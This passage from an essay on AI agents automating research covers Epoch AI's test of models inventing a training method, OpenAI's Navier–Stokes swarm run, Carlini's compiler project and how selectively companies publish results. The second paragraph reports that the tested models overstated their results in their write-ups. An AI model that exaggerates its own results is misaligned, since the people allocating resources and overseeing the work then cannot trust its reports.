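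Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) tested something closer to research judgement than steering code, which is partly a matter of catching mistakes. Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen, and paid for thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence about invention.

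This resembles the test Wolf proposed, in which a model has to rediscover something that people found after its training ended, but it was easier in one respect because Epoch AI had already chosen the question. The models also overstated their results when they wrote them up. In a swarm that would be a serious fault, because the person or instance allocating chips has to rely on such reports, and an exaggerated one would divert computing from better ideas. Lean catches this in mathematics, but in machine learning somebody has to rerun the experiment.

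Running more instances also can't eliminate the time that experiments take. 许 reports that Brown sees this as the main bottleneck for AI that improves AI, because a researcher often has to train one model and study the result before knowing what to train next. Brown thought that making research three times faster would already be enormous, though he did not rule out a speedup of only 50% or as much as tenfold. In his view, the Navier–Stokes run is a poor guide to how a country of geniuses would do in a laboratory, because mathematicians need little besides thought.

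### What the companies leave out

Companies choose which runs to publish and have little reason to announce failures, so the public record can make success look more common than it is. OpenAI disclosed more than most companies do about this run. Its agents used about 300 billion tokens across all the problems they tried, so about 170 billion went to problems other than Navier–Stokes. The only other success the company described was the Euler proof. Readers can't tell how many similar efforts at OpenAI or elsewhere have produced nothing.

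The companies also hold most of the evidence about who guided whom. OpenAI says it offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all the prompts it had used. Companies would do well to make the same offer routinely to independent mathematicians, since the prompts show what the staff told the agents and when.

None of the three runs had a comparison group, unlike Anthropic's controlled tests of swarms against separate instances. To learn what coordination added to the Navier–Stokes result, OpenAI would have had to give the same budget of 130 billion tokens to agents that could not communicate, at a cost of several million dollars. That test would be hard to run now, because a model that has read the proof would no longer be solving the same problem. OpenAI's groups varied in size, but the effect of size is hard to isolate because they also had different instructions and hints, and some switched to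 a better model partway through.

Carlini's compiler project comes closest to a comparison, because he gave it to each model in the Claude 4 series. Claude Opus 4.5 produced a compiler that passed large test suites but could not build any large real program, while Opus 4.6 produced one that built Linux. This fits Brown's view that model strength matters most, though Carlini was also improving his tests as he went.

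All three populations belonged to one owner and worked towards one goal, so these runs changed hardly any of the variables that the scenarios leave open. No instance had to pay for its own hardware or serve a customer whose interests conflicted with another customer's, and the runs can't show how instances would have divided the work under those conditions.
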